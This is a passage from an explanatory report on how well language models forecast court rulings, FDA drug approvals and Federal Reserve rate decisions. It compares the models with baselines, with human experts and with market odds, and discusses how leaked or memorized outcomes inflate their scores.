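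Eight models answered "neither" in more than half of the cases, so the researchers left them off the published scale. The other 32 all fell to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and former Justice Kennedy, and a few small models were further left than Justice Jackson. Most models still agreed with Republican and Democratic appointees at similar rates, because many of the cases were unanimous or nearly so.

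A model that gave its own vote as its forecast would therefore do reasonably well in the unanimous cases and predict too many liberal wins in the divided ones. Stillwell and Harrington found a different error, too many predicted ideological splits. That suggests that the models in their test relied on assumptions about the justices, though cruder ones than a good court-watcher's. Aldahoul and colleagues asked each model how it would vote, not how the Court would rule, so their scale can't show whether a model sets its own views aside when forecasting.

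### Subtracting the party line

Stillwell and Harrington credited much of their models' accuracy on individual justices to ideology. To separate ideology from legal analysis, researchers can compare the models with a baseline that uses only ideology. The baseline ranks the justices from left to right by their past votes, identifies the conservative side of the new case, and predicts that the conservatives will vote for that side and the liberals against it. A language model's margin over this baseline is the most that case-specific reasoning can have added.

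Suppose a rule that every justice votes the party line predicts 80 of 100 votes correctly. In the other 20, a justice departed from the party line. A language model follows the rule on 85 votes and predicts a departure on 15, and nine of those 15 are correct. The model gains nine votes and loses six, so it scores 83. That is far better than a coin flip, but only three points of it came from anything other than ideology. The model also missed 11 of the 20 departures. The number of departures it caught and the number it predicted wrongly are better evidence of legal reasoning than its overall score.

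Stiglitz did not compare the Experience Model with a rule of this kind. The closest comparison in his results is with the rerun of the older random forest, which uses the justices' leanings but no documents. The Experience Model predicted about 30 more of the 501 votes in OT2024 correctly, so the documents seem to have improved its predictions.

Most of what the models added came from the oral argument. Without the transcripts, the Experience Model got one case fewer right than it would have by always predicting reversal, so the briefs and the lower court's opinion alone gave it no advantage on outcomes. The transcripts helped a great deal with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson and hardly at all with Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. A hostile question from Justice Jackson is specific to the case, so a rule based only on ideology would miss it. But a reporter in the courtroom can use it as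 a clue to how she is leaning without any view on who has the better legal argument.

### *Thompson* and *Paxton*

Stiglitz discusses two cases from OT2024 in which the Experience Model got the votes of Justices Alito and Thomas wrong. It missed a departure from the party line in one case and predicted one that did not happen in the other.

In *Thompson v. United States*, the defendant was Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman who had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over collection, he said he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of one loan, and did not mention the other two, according to The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States* (2025). A jury convicted him under a law against knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the agency. The appeals court upheld the conviction because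 it thought the law also covered misleading statements.

The Experience Model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to affirm, presumably because both usually side with prosecutors. All nine justices voted the other way, vacating the appeals court's judgment and sending the case back without deciding whether Thompson's statement was false. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion relied on the wording of the law, which uses "false" and not "misleading", as the ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren’t illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says* reported. Stiglitz thinks the model gave too much weight to the two justices' ideology and too little to their textualism, the practice of reading a law by the ordinary meaning of its words. A forecaster who looked only at the legal question would probably have done better on these two votes. Criminal procedure was also the model's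 worst area over the whole term, with six of ten cases right, the same as always predicting reversal.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check that their visitors are adults. The sites argued that this burdened adults' freedom of speech, and a trial judge blocked the law. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, lifted the block on age checks, according to Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*. The websites took the case to the Supreme Court, so a vote to affirm was a vote for Texas. Stiglitz's article mistakenly describes a vote to reverse as upholding the law.

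The Experience Model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote to reverse. Both voted to affirm, and Thomas wrote the opinion for a 6–3 majority, with Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson dissenting. An ideology-only rule that treated Texas as the conservative side would have predicted every vote correctly. Stiglitz suggests that the model had learned that conservative justices often use the First Amendment to strike down regulation, and applied this pattern to a regulation that conservatives wanted.

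The *Paxton* error has at least two other explanations. The model may have defaulted to reversal, as it often does, or it may have expected a reversal on legal grounds, as a careful lawyer could have. JURIST's *US Supreme Court upholds Texas pornography age-verification law* (2025) explains that the Fifth Circuit had asked only whether the law was rationally related to a legitimate interest. This is the most lenient test in constitutional law. The justices decided that the law had to meet a stricter test, intermediate scrutiny. They could have sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to apply that test, but they applied it themselves and upheld the law. A model that correctly predicted which test the justices would require could still have got the vote wrong.

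*Paxton* is evidence against the simplest charge, that the model only guesses the party line, because that guess would have been right and the model was wrong. It is weak evidence of legal reasoning, though, because one can explain almost any wrong prediction after the fact by saying the model relied too much on ideology or too much on doctrine. Stiglitz offers both explanations tentatively.

An experiment like the ones on the federal judges would be a better test. A researcher could rewrite the *Thompson* file so that the law punished "false or misleading" statements, leave everything else the same and run the model again. If its forecasts for Alito and Thomas stayed at "affirm" under both versions, the wording of the law did not affect them. The researcher could then restore the wording and change the defendant from a politician to a bank, or give the case to a different appeals court,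 to see whether details irrelevant to the legal question changed the forecasts. Because the model gives a probability for every vote, even a small shift would be visible.

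## What do legal benchmarks show about other courts?

Researchers have tested language models on many courts besides the US Supreme Court and often report high scores. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Few legal benchmarks limit the model to information available before the court decided, and without that limit a score isn't evidence of forecasting ability.

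### What a benchmark asks

Legal benchmarks mostly ask a model to do one of three things:

- classify a passage, for example by saying whether a clause in a website's terms of service is unfair
- apply a rule to a set of stated facts
- output a judgment, for example by saying whether a claimant won

The two best-known collections are LexGLUE and LegalBench. LexGLUE, which Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2022, combines seven English-language datasets, and most of its tasks involve sorting documents into categories. LegalBench, from 2023, has 162 tasks from 40 contributors, and Posner and Saran note that it covers six types of legal reasoning.

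Newer collections are larger. Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) introduced CaselawQA in *Lawma*, with 260 tasks based on published opinions of the US Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tested, got 78 percent right, and a far smaller model they had fine-tuned got 87 percent. Stronger general-purpose models have since come out, but a higher score would not show that a model can forecast decisions, because the opinions come from cases already decided. In one task, for example, the model reads a Supreme Court opinion and reports how the Court disposed of the case.

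Applying a rule to stated facts is closer to forecasting, but the parties usually dispute the facts. Suppose the law forbids firing an employee for reporting a safety hazard. If a benchmark question states that a manager fired a worker for this reason, any competent model will answer that the worker wins. In a real case, the manager would say that the worker was always late, and the result would depend on whom the tribunal believed. If there is a 60 percent chance that it believes the worker, even a model that applies the rule perfectly can only give the worker a 60 percent chance of winning. Judges also depart from rules, as many did in the car accident experiment.

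### Predicting judgments from text

Legal judgment prediction is the field that trains and tests models to output a court's decision from a text about the case. Much of the recent work follows a 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a model to distinguish violations from non-violations in published judgments on three articles of the convention, using equal numbers of each. The model was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. The facts of the case were the most useful part of the text, which the researchers saw as support for the legal realists' view of judging.

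Later studies of the same court usually give a model the facts and ask whether each article was violated. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) points out that this ignores which articles the applicant's lawyer invoked. A correct "no" may mean that the model predicted a claim would fail, or only that it ruled out an article nobody had raised, which is much easier.

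Similar work exists for many other countries. In *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), a model predicts from the facts whether an Indian court will accept or reject a petition. *Predicting Brazilian Court Decisions* (Lage-Freitas, Allende-Cid and colleagues, 2022) reports a score of about 80 percent on 4,043 cases from one court. The value of such a score depends on where the text came from.

### Facts that the court wrote after deciding

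The text usually comes from the judgment itself, and this is the central flaw of the field. It arises in these steps:

1. The parties file their claims and responses, which often contradict each other.
2. The court hears the evidence and decides whom it believes.
3. A judge writes a judgment that sets out the facts as the court found them, the reasons and the result.
4. Years later, a researcher downloads the judgment, deletes the result and gives the facts to a model.
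5. The model "predicts" a result that the judge already knew when writing the facts.

Some clues are obvious, such as a sentence saying that the claimant "failed to establish" an allegation. Others are harder to remove. A judge who has rejected a claim has little reason to describe the evidence for it at length, so even the choice of facts can reveal who won. A lawyer advising a client at step 1 doesn't have these clues.

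In an extreme example from Saudi Arabia, Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?*, gave models both the facts and the court's reasons in commercial cases and asked them to write the judgment. In their sample case, an investor wants money back from a fruit-importing company. The reasons already state that the company must repay it and cover the legal fees, so the model only has to restate this as an order. The researchers scored the models on how closely their wording resembled the real judgment, which doesn't show how often they named the right winner.

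Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed the field in 2023 and distinguished forecasting from two easier tasks. In outcome identification, the model finds a verdict stated in the text. In outcome classification, the model infers the verdict from a text that was written after the decision but has had the verdict removed. Only 12 of the 171 papers they reviewed (7 percent) forecast decisions, according to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024). Those 12 papers reported much lower accuracy than the rest.

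Medvedeva and colleagues had already measured the effect on one court in 2021. When they replaced the European judgments with documents that existed before the court ruled, their models' performance dropped. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because early documents can also lack legitimate information that later influenced the judges.

### Workers' compensation in North Carolina

A recent American study compares early and late texts directly. When an injured worker in North Carolina disputes an insurer's decision, a state commission holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. Manathunga and Doan (2026), in *Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, collected 15,406 of these records from 1990 to 2024. They asked eight general-purpose models to predict whether the worker won, using two different parts of the record:

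- the issues, a list of the questions for the hearing, which Manathunga and Doan treat as known before a worker even hires a lawyer
- the findings of fact, the commission's account of the evidence

About 6,100 records had a usable list of issues, and about 14,200 had findings. The table also shows the best result from older methods that Manathunga and Doan trained on past cases, and the score from always predicting a win for the worker.

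| Forecaster | From the issues | From the findings of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Eight prompted models, average | 51% | 84% |
| Weakest prompted model | 38% | 76% |
| Best prompted model | 56% | 87% |
| Best older method, trained on past cases | 69% | 77% |
| Always "worker wins" | 63% | 65% |

The prompted models look like excellent forecasters when given the findings, but when given the issues instead, they all did worse than the rule that uses none of the text.

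Before the hearing, the parties don't know which version of events the commission will accept. Manathunga and Doan nevertheless assume that the findings also "exist beforehand", since the underlying events have already happened. In one record, the commission's findings include a doctor's opinion, confirmed under oath, that the lumps on the worker's hands had nothing to do with the accident. An insurer might have known that opinion early on, but it could not have known that the commission would choose to include it.

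The 33-point gap overstates the effect of the findings, because the prompted models also made poor use of the issues. They seem not to have accounted for workers usually winning. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weakest, predicted that almost every worker would lose. Its published scores imply that it correctly identified 98 percent of the losing claims but only about 4 percent of the winning ones. Stating the base rate in one sentence of the prompt would probably have brought the models up to about 63 percent. The remaining gap of about 20 points is a better estimate of what the findings added, but the study can't show how much of that came from legitimate evidence and how much from the findings revealing the commission's verdict.

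The older methods gained only eight points from the findings. They had learned the base rate from past cases, but they mostly work from patterns of words and understand narrative less well. Language models' reading skill also helps them notice who has won, so this kind of leakage may inflate their scores more than those of simpler programs.

### Removing the giveaways

Researchers have tried to remove the results from judgments instead of discarding the judgments. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One judgment often settles several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, and the models predicted each claim separately as a win, a loss or "other". They read a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts,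 which a language model had extracted from the judgment with instructions to leave out the result.

Their measure is the macro-F1 score. For each possible outcome, precision *P* is the share of predictions of that outcome that were correct, and recall *R* is the share of its actual occurrences that the model caught. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, so a model cannot do well by ignoring the rarer ones. Always predicting "loss" would be right for about 49 percent of the claims but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.22.

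The best model scored 0.62. The researchers then used another language model to look for phrases that might reveal the result, and it flagged 200 of the 5,000 in the vocabulary. A model given only those 200 phrases scored 0.56. But when the researchers deleted them and retrained the best model, it still scored 0.616.

Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments are usable if researchers check them for leaks. The evidence is mixed. The list of phrases is unreliable. A law professor classified a sample of 30 without seeing the language model's answers and agreed with it on only 53 percent. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", could be part of the name of a common wage claim, which the worker would have known from the start. Deleting the phrases also doesn't remove what the judge's choice of facts may reveal. The small drop in the score could therefore mean that the model has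 learned something real about employment disputes, or that the remaining text leaks as well.

### Outcomes the model has already read

The second form of leakage is memorized outcomes, which may have raised the prompted models' scores on OT2023. Memorization can distort a test even if the researcher gives the model only documents from before the decision. Posner and Saran cite this risk as a reason for using an experimental case instead of published ones.

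Manathunga and Doan tested for this kind of memory by removing names and dates from the records and asking two of the models to identify the case number, the year and the parties. Neither model could. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model could associate the detailed facts of a case with its outcome without being able to identify the case. The poor scores on the issues don't rule out memory either, since a short list of questions may be too generic for a model to match to a particular case.

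They also wanted to test the models on rulings newer than the models, but failed to get such a sample, mainly because companies update their models so often.

Recording the forecast before the court decides, as Stiglitz did for OT2025, prevents both forms of leakage. The court has not yet written its version of the facts, so the forecaster has to work from the parties' filings.

Busy tribunals are well suited to testing forecasts on new disputes. The North Carolina records average about 440 disputes a year. A researcher who recorded a forecast for each new one could estimate a model's accuracy after one year with a standard error of about two percentage points, compared with nearly six for a Supreme Court term. The obstacle is access. For example, the claim forms that start a case in the UK Employment Tribunal are largely closed to researchers.

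### Pending cases in American civil courts

Where filings are available, researchers can simulate forecasts made at earlier dates. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, assembled 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and court orders. At each document, their system estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only the record up to that point. A language model extracted information from every document, and boosted decision trees converted it into probabilities. Kaufman and colleagues used the same kind of algorithm for the Supreme Court. The strongest predictor was how often plaintiffs had won in the most similar earlier cases.

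The researchers trained the system on the 80 percent of cases that began earliest and tested it on the rest. It was right for 61 percent of the documents, compared with 45 percent for always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome. Accuracy is measured per document, so long cases count more. A small leak into the training data is also possible, because the training set may include slow cases that ended after some of the newer ones.

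The system's accuracy varied widely between cases. For about one document in twenty, it gave a win or a loss more than a 90 percent chance, and those forecasts were right 95 to 97 percent of the time. Lera and colleagues also compared the full system with a simpler version given only basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of party. In the most predictable cases where the two disagreed, the full system was right 90 percent of the time and the simpler one 2 percent. In the least predictable cases, the two were about equally accurate, so the extra information did not help.

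Forecasts also did not become more certain as a case went on, once the researchers accounted for its eventual length. Some cases were hard to predict from the first filing, and these lasted longer. Contested decisions are likely to be in this group, so a model may not predict them well even if it reads more. Lera and colleagues can't tell whether the law left these cases open or the public record lacked the decisive information.

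No lawyers made competing forecasts. Lera and colleagues cite research showing that litigants and their lawyers tend to be overconfident about their own cases. That is a reason to doubt advocates' estimates, but it doesn't show how they would compare with this system's.

### Models against human experts

Direct comparisons with human experts outside the US Supreme Court are rare, and the strongest results for models come from systems trained on thousands of past cases. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals*, trained three models on 612,961 appeals from small claims courts in one Brazilian federal court region. About two-thirds of the cases in these courts concern social security or welfare benefits. The models read only the trial court's decision and predicted how a panel of three judges would rule on the appeal. Because that decision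 exists before the panel rules, their task is much closer to real forecasting than most work in the field.

The panels affirm 79 percent of the time, so the researchers used the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than chance. The best model scored 0.369, and 22 human experts scored 0.125.

As a simplified example, suppose that a panel reverses 21 of 100 appeals and that each forecaster also predicts 21 reversals. A forecaster who picked at random would get about four or five of those predictions right, one with the experts' score six or seven, and one with the model's score ten or eleven. The model would be right in 79 of the 100 appeals overall, the same as someone who always predicted "affirm". It would be much better than the experts at identifying successful appeals, but about half of its predicted reversals would be wrong.

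Two comparisons cover the UK Employment Tribunal. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) asked two doctoral students in employment law, outside experts with no part in the disputes, to predict the outcomes of 1,371 cases. For each case, the students had a summary that GPT-4 had extracted from the judgment, averaging 88 words of facts and 34 words of claims. They marked a prediction as low-confidence when the case was complex or the summary left out too much. Models fine-tuned on past cases did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts alone.

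Watson and colleagues gave two legal experts the same kind of material and published the scores:

| Court | Human experts | Prompted model | Best trained model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian federal appeals | 0.125 (22 experts) | not tested | 0.369 | Matthews correlation |
| UK Employment Tribunal | about 0.51 (two experts) | 0.47 to 0.54 | 0.62 | macro-F1 |

In the UK test, the fairest comparison is between the experts and DeepSeek, a prompted model that also had no special training. DeepSeek roughly matched the experts, scoring slightly below them without examples and slightly above them with five. The trained model had learned from about 32,000 claims, and had picked up how the tribunal's judgments tend to describe winners and losers. The model given only the 200 suspect phrases also beat the experts, which is a good reason not to attribute the trained model's lead to better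 legal judgment.

The summaries also put the experts at a disadvantage. An employment lawyer would normally read the contract and the emails, question the client and judge how each witness would come across. The experts had half a minute with a summary of about a hundred words, so their score is probably well below what a lawyer with the full file could achieve.

A small test on California Supreme Court cases gave the models more material. In 2025 Kirk Jenkins, an appellate lawyer, had two versions of ChatGPT forecast the result and the vote count in the court's 25 most recent cases, with nothing to go on but what was said at oral argument. *Can AI forecast California Supreme Court rulings?* (Jenkins, 2025) connects the test to an old dispute among appellate lawyers about whether the court has already decided a case before oral argument. If it has, the justices' questions may reveal the decision,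 which would make the transcripts more useful to a forecaster.

The transcripts date from before the rulings, so they could not contain the results. Web search could have found them if it was switched on and the court had already ruled. With only 25 cases, the standard error for a forecaster with 75% accuracy is about nine percentage points, so either version of ChatGPT would have needed a very large lead over the other, or over a simple base rate, to rule out luck.

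## Can language models forecast regulators?

Some public bodies ought to be easier to forecast than courts. A drug regulator applies a written standard and works to a deadline. Its staff publish analyses before the decision, and outside experts sometimes vote in public on what it should do. A central bank meets on dates announced in advance, and its officials give speeches about their intentions. But one official or a small board makes the final decision and may depart from this advice.

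Any forecaster can look up a vote or a market price that is right about nine times in ten, so beating the base rate is a modest achievement for a language model.

### How well advisers predict the FDA

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug is safe and effective. The agency commits to a target date for its decision, called the PDUFA date after the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. TheraRadar's *PDUFA Calendar* (2026) lists this date as ten months after the agency accepts an ordinary application and six months after it accepts a priority one. The agency can approve the drug, extend the review, or send a complete response letter, which turns the application down.

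Before deciding, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside specialists and some patient and industry representatives. The meetings are public by law and can reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. The committee's vote doesn't bind the agency.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, the committee voted on a new drug, and four of those votes were ties. The table shows what the FDA did with the other 215 drugs.

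| Committee's vote | Drugs | Approved within a year | Not approved within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 149 | 127 | 22 |
| Against approval | 66 | 8 | 58 |
| All | 215 | 135 | 80 |

A forecaster who repeated the committee's vote would have been right about 185 of the 215 drugs (86 percent), compared with 135 (63 percent) for always predicting approval. A forecaster who gave an 85 percent chance of approval after a favorable vote and 12 percent after an unfavorable one would have a Brier score of 0.12, about half the 0.23 for giving every drug a 63 percent chance. Those percentages come from the same data used to score them, so both scores are slightly better than they would be on new decisions. Earlier studies that Daval and colleagues cite found that the FDA departed from its advisers more often, in 22 percent of cases from 2008 to 2015 and 28 percent of new drug decisions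 from 1997 to 2006.

The base rate of 63 percent covers only drugs that the FDA sent to a committee. The agency has less reason to ask for advice when the evidence is clear, so the approval rate for all applications is probably higher.

How often the FDA departs from its advisers' votes also depends on the time window. By November 2022 the agency had approved 20 of the 60 drugs whose most recent vote was unfavorable. The median wait between an unfavorable vote and approval was 700 days, long enough for new evidence to arrive, compared with 74 days after a favorable one. Some approvals after unfavorable votes came much faster, including that of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which the agency approved in 2021 after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it.

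The FDA's outside advisers are an odd benchmark for a model's forecasts, because they vote on what the agency should do and the agency listens to them. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for why the two agree so often. The advisers may persuade the agency, they may anticipate its decision, or the agency may set up the committee to favor the decision it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that about half of the voters at 88 meetings were temporary members. Their majority view matched the FDA's later action 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for permanent members. The gap is in the direction one would expect if the agency picked sympathetic temporary members, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

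This benchmark is also becoming rare. The FDA held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but only 6 percent in 2021, so forecasters now usually have no committee vote to use.

### A test on cancer drugs

Statistical models of drug approval are older than language models. In 2019 Andrew Lo, Kien Wei Siah and Chi Heem Wong published a machine-learning model that used statistical imputation to fill gaps in the data with estimates, and a data science contest named after Novartis addressed the same problem. More recent work, such as *AUTOCT* (2025), which uses language-model agents, predicts whether a clinical trial will succeed rather than whether the drug will be approved. The FDA can still reject a drug that succeeds in its trial, because it may object to the trial's design or the size of the benefit.

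Fuerte, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Use Artificial Intelligence to Predict Regulatory Approval*, asked language models to predict approval itself. They gave published reports of 208 late-stage cancer trials to two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The models scored twelve features of each trial for or against approval, then predicted the approval decision. In one version, they could also consult the FDA's written guidance.

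Of the 208 trials, 79 led to an approval, and both models correctly predicted all of them. GPT-5-mini with the guidance also wrongly predicted approval for about 10 of the other 129 trials, and without the guidance for about 13. GPT-4.1-mini did so for about 20 either way. GPT-5-mini was therefore correct on roughly 95 percent of the trials, compared with about 62 percent for always predicting "no approval."

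The high score is weak evidence that the models can forecast approvals. All of the trials began by January 2021, and OpenAI released both models in 2025, so the models had probably read about many of the approvals. The published report of a trial also shows whether the drug worked. Many of the 129 trials without an approval presumably failed, and companies seldom apply for approval after a failed trial, so the models may mostly have been separating successful trials from failed ones. Consistent with this, they gave the most weight to the trial's main measure of success, patients' survival, and the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of deaths or relapses in the two groups. A useful baseline would be a rule that predicts approval whenever the drug clearly prolonged survival, but Fuerte and colleagues don't report one.

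They didn't test any human forecasters either. No published study appears to directly compare a language model's forecasts with those of the FDA's advisers or the analysts who follow drug companies for investors.

Share prices at least reflect investors' expectations. Investors treat the PDUFA date as a yes-or-no event, according to RTTNews' *What Is a PDUFA Date?* If a small company's shares would be worth $30 after the FDA approved its only drug and $10 after a refusal, a price of $26 implies an 80 percent chance of approval, because (26 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.8. But nobody knows the two values exactly, and the share price of a company with several drugs reflects all of them, so share prices give a much rougher forecast than a contract on the decision itself.

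### A standard that moved

Past decisions are a less reliable guide when an agency changes its rules. Prime Therapeutics' *11 major drug decisions anticipated in early 2026* reports that the FDA now asks for one trial of a novel product rather than two. In 2025 the FDA also approved the first product under a new voucher for companies that align with national priorities, according to Prime Therapeutics' *Quarterly Drug Pipeline* (2026). A model trained only on older approvals would have no examples of either. A prompt can include the new rule, but the model still has to predict how strictly reviewers will apply it.

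The trade publication Pink Sheet has questioned whether the FDA applies its standards evenly. Its article *US FDA Inconsistency?* contrasts leucovorin, where the size of the effect counted in the drug's favor, with idebenone, which needs a new trial. Pink Sheet also reported that the FDA had revised a rejection letter to the drug company Corcept, an unusual step, and expected consistency to be the agency's biggest challenge in 2026. Yet the FDA approved 58 novel drugs in 2025, close to its ten-year average of 56, and its median review times matched its deadlines. The complaints suggest that individual decisions surprised people who follow the agency closely, but measuring how often analysts were wrong would require their dated forecasts.

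The FDA has begun to publish its rejection letters for unapproved drugs, which should help future forecasters because models can learn the agency's reasons for refusing drugs as well as for approving them. But Pink Sheet suspects that the agency may now write the letters with the public in mind, which would make them less candid.

The FDA began 2026 with 55 novel drugs under review, about as many as the cases the Supreme Court decides in a term. A researcher could easily set up a fair test by publishing a probability of approval for each drug before its target date. Since the agency probably approves most applications, a forecaster would have to predict the refusals to show skill, just as a Supreme Court forecaster has to predict the less common affirmances.

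### Simulating the Federal Reserve

Interest rate decisions have attracted far more modeling. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the target range for the main US short-term interest rate. Its twelve voting members are seven governors in Washington and five presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks, and it normally meets eight times a year. Most of its decisions are to raise, lower or hold the rate, and changes are usually in steps of 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points).

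Several research groups have simulated committees with language models. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an early example, took model agents through a five-stage meeting. It got six of the eight 2018 meetings right.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used one GPT-4o agent to read market prices, another to draft three policy options, and three composite "members", based on clusters of real policymakers, to debate and vote. The best version correctly forecast 15 of the 16 Federal Reserve rate decisions in 2023 and 2024, compared with nine for always predicting no change. It got the direction right every time, and its average error implies that its one miss was off by a quarter point.

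But the system's inputs included FedWatch, a service that converts futures prices into probabilities for each meeting. Agents that repeat the market's forecast will be accurate whenever the market is, so the result can't show that they add anything to it. Running the same agents without the market odds would show how much the agents contribute. GPT-4o's training data also ran to October 2023, so it may have included the outcomes of six of the sixteen meetings. Hou and colleagues respond that their agents reason from current data rather than from memory, and they acknowledge that 16 meetings is a small test.

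Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, gave seven agents fixed outlooks. Two were hawks, who favor higher rates to control inflation, two were doves, who favor lower rates, and three were neutral. Each agent predicted the Fed's rate decision from economic data and the Beige Book, the Fed's survey of regional conditions published two weeks before a meeting. The agents then saw one another's answers and revised their own until they agreed or the debate ended in a majority vote. Takano and colleagues report that debate beat a standard single model.

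The study's choice of meetings makes its result hard to apply to a real forecast. It excluded every meeting whose decision matched the one before or after it, because those were considered too easy. In the 60 meetings that remained, the committee never repeated its previous decision. A forecaster who knew this could rule out one of the three answers, but someone forecasting a real meeting can't know it.

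### Twelve agents and 218 meetings

The most thorough simulation is by Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*. They gave each of the twelve voting members an agent built on GPT-4o, with a biography, known policy leanings and the economic data available before the meeting. A simulated meeting runs as follows:

1. Each agent recommends a rate and states its confidence.
2. The agents discuss the economy without naming a rate.
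3. They discuss policy and say which rate they now favor.
4. The agent playing the chair proposes a rate, and the others vote.
5. If a majority dissents, the median of the members' preferred rates becomes the result.

Kazinnik and Sinclair treat each agent's view as a bell curve around its recommended rate. The width of the curve depends on the agent's confidence *c*, a number between 0 and 1:

*σ* = 25 × (1 − *c*) / *c* basis points

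An agent with 50 percent confidence has a spread of 25 basis points, and one with 80 percent confidence has a spread of about 6. Agents treat each argument as a noisy signal about the right rate, so an unsure agent moves further toward that signal than a confident one does.

The simulation covered 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, starting each time from the Fed's actual previous decision. The three simpler methods used for comparison were a formula that combines the same agents' opinions without discussion, a forecast that always predicts no change, and the Taylor rule, which calculates an interest rate from economic conditions.

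| Forecaster | Average error, all 218 meetings | Direction right | Average error, 74 meetings with a change | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 points | 91% | 12.8 points | 92% |
| Same opinions, combined by formula | 7.5 points | 93% | 13.6 points | 91% |
| No change | 12.6 points | 66% | 37.0 points | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 points | 28% | 35.0 points | 66% |

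The simulated committee was much better than the no-change rule when the Fed changed rates, which is when a forecast is most useful. The discussion did not make the forecasts more accurate, and removing it altogether slightly lowered the average error, from 8.3 to 8.0 points. It did increase agreement, since leaving out parts of it raised dissent by about 40 percent. A researcher who only wants a forecast could average the members' opinions without simulating a discussion.

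The simulation may have relied on GPT-4o's memory of the Fed's decisions, since the model could state the decision for 97 percent of the meetings when asked directly. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that it didn't, because its average error was 8.2 points for meetings before the end of GPT-4o's training data and 9.1 for the 22 meetings after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its worst errors also came at famous meetings, such as the emergency cut of March 2020, whose outcomes the model could recall correctly.

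The argument is reasonable, but the 22 later meetings favored the no-change rule. The Fed made six cuts in that period, totaling 175 basis points, so always predicting no change would have had an average error of 175 / 22, or 8.0 points, slightly better than the simulated committee's 9.1. Part of the committee's error comes from forecasts that are not rounded to quarter points, so direction is a fairer measure. Over a period one meeting longer, the committee got the direction right at 18 of 23 meetings, and the no-change rule would have done so at 17. These are the only meetings that could not have been in the model's training data.

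Research on inflation forecasting gives more reason for caution. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's forecasts matched standard methods when they asked it to pretend it was in the past, but the forecasts they collected in real time were mostly inaccurate and out of date.

The simulated committee's early forecasts were also wrong. On 10 April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions for the rest of the year's meetings that implied a cut in April and a rise in June, but the Fed held both times. They later corrected the software, and the new version gets both meetings right, but by then the results were known. They have committed to publishing each forecast from July onward in the week before the meeting, next to the market odds. Their paper lists 3.58 percent for July, in effect a forecast of no change, and the Fed held.

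### Traders are the rival to beat

Markets are the natural human benchmark for language models, and a demanding one. Traders in fed funds futures bet on the average interest rate after a meeting, and anyone can convert the price into a probability. If the Fed will either hold or raise by 25 basis points, and the price implies an expected rise of 3 basis points, the chance of a rise is 3/25, or 12 percent. Brooks (2026), in *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?*, reported this pricing on the day before the announcement of 28 October 2026. Four hours before the Fed announced a hold, the market-implied chance of one was 90.6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Holds Rates at 3.75% to 4.00% After Markets Favored October Pause* (2026).

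The conversion works only when there are two plausible outcomes. Kalshi sells a separate contract on each possible rate, so its prices give a probability for every one. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compares the two markets' forecasts on the day of each decision since 2022. Futures were off by one basis point on average, while Kalshi's most likely outcome was right every time. The difference came from September 2024, when traders were divided between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. Kalshi's traders leaned toward the half-point cut, which the Fed made.

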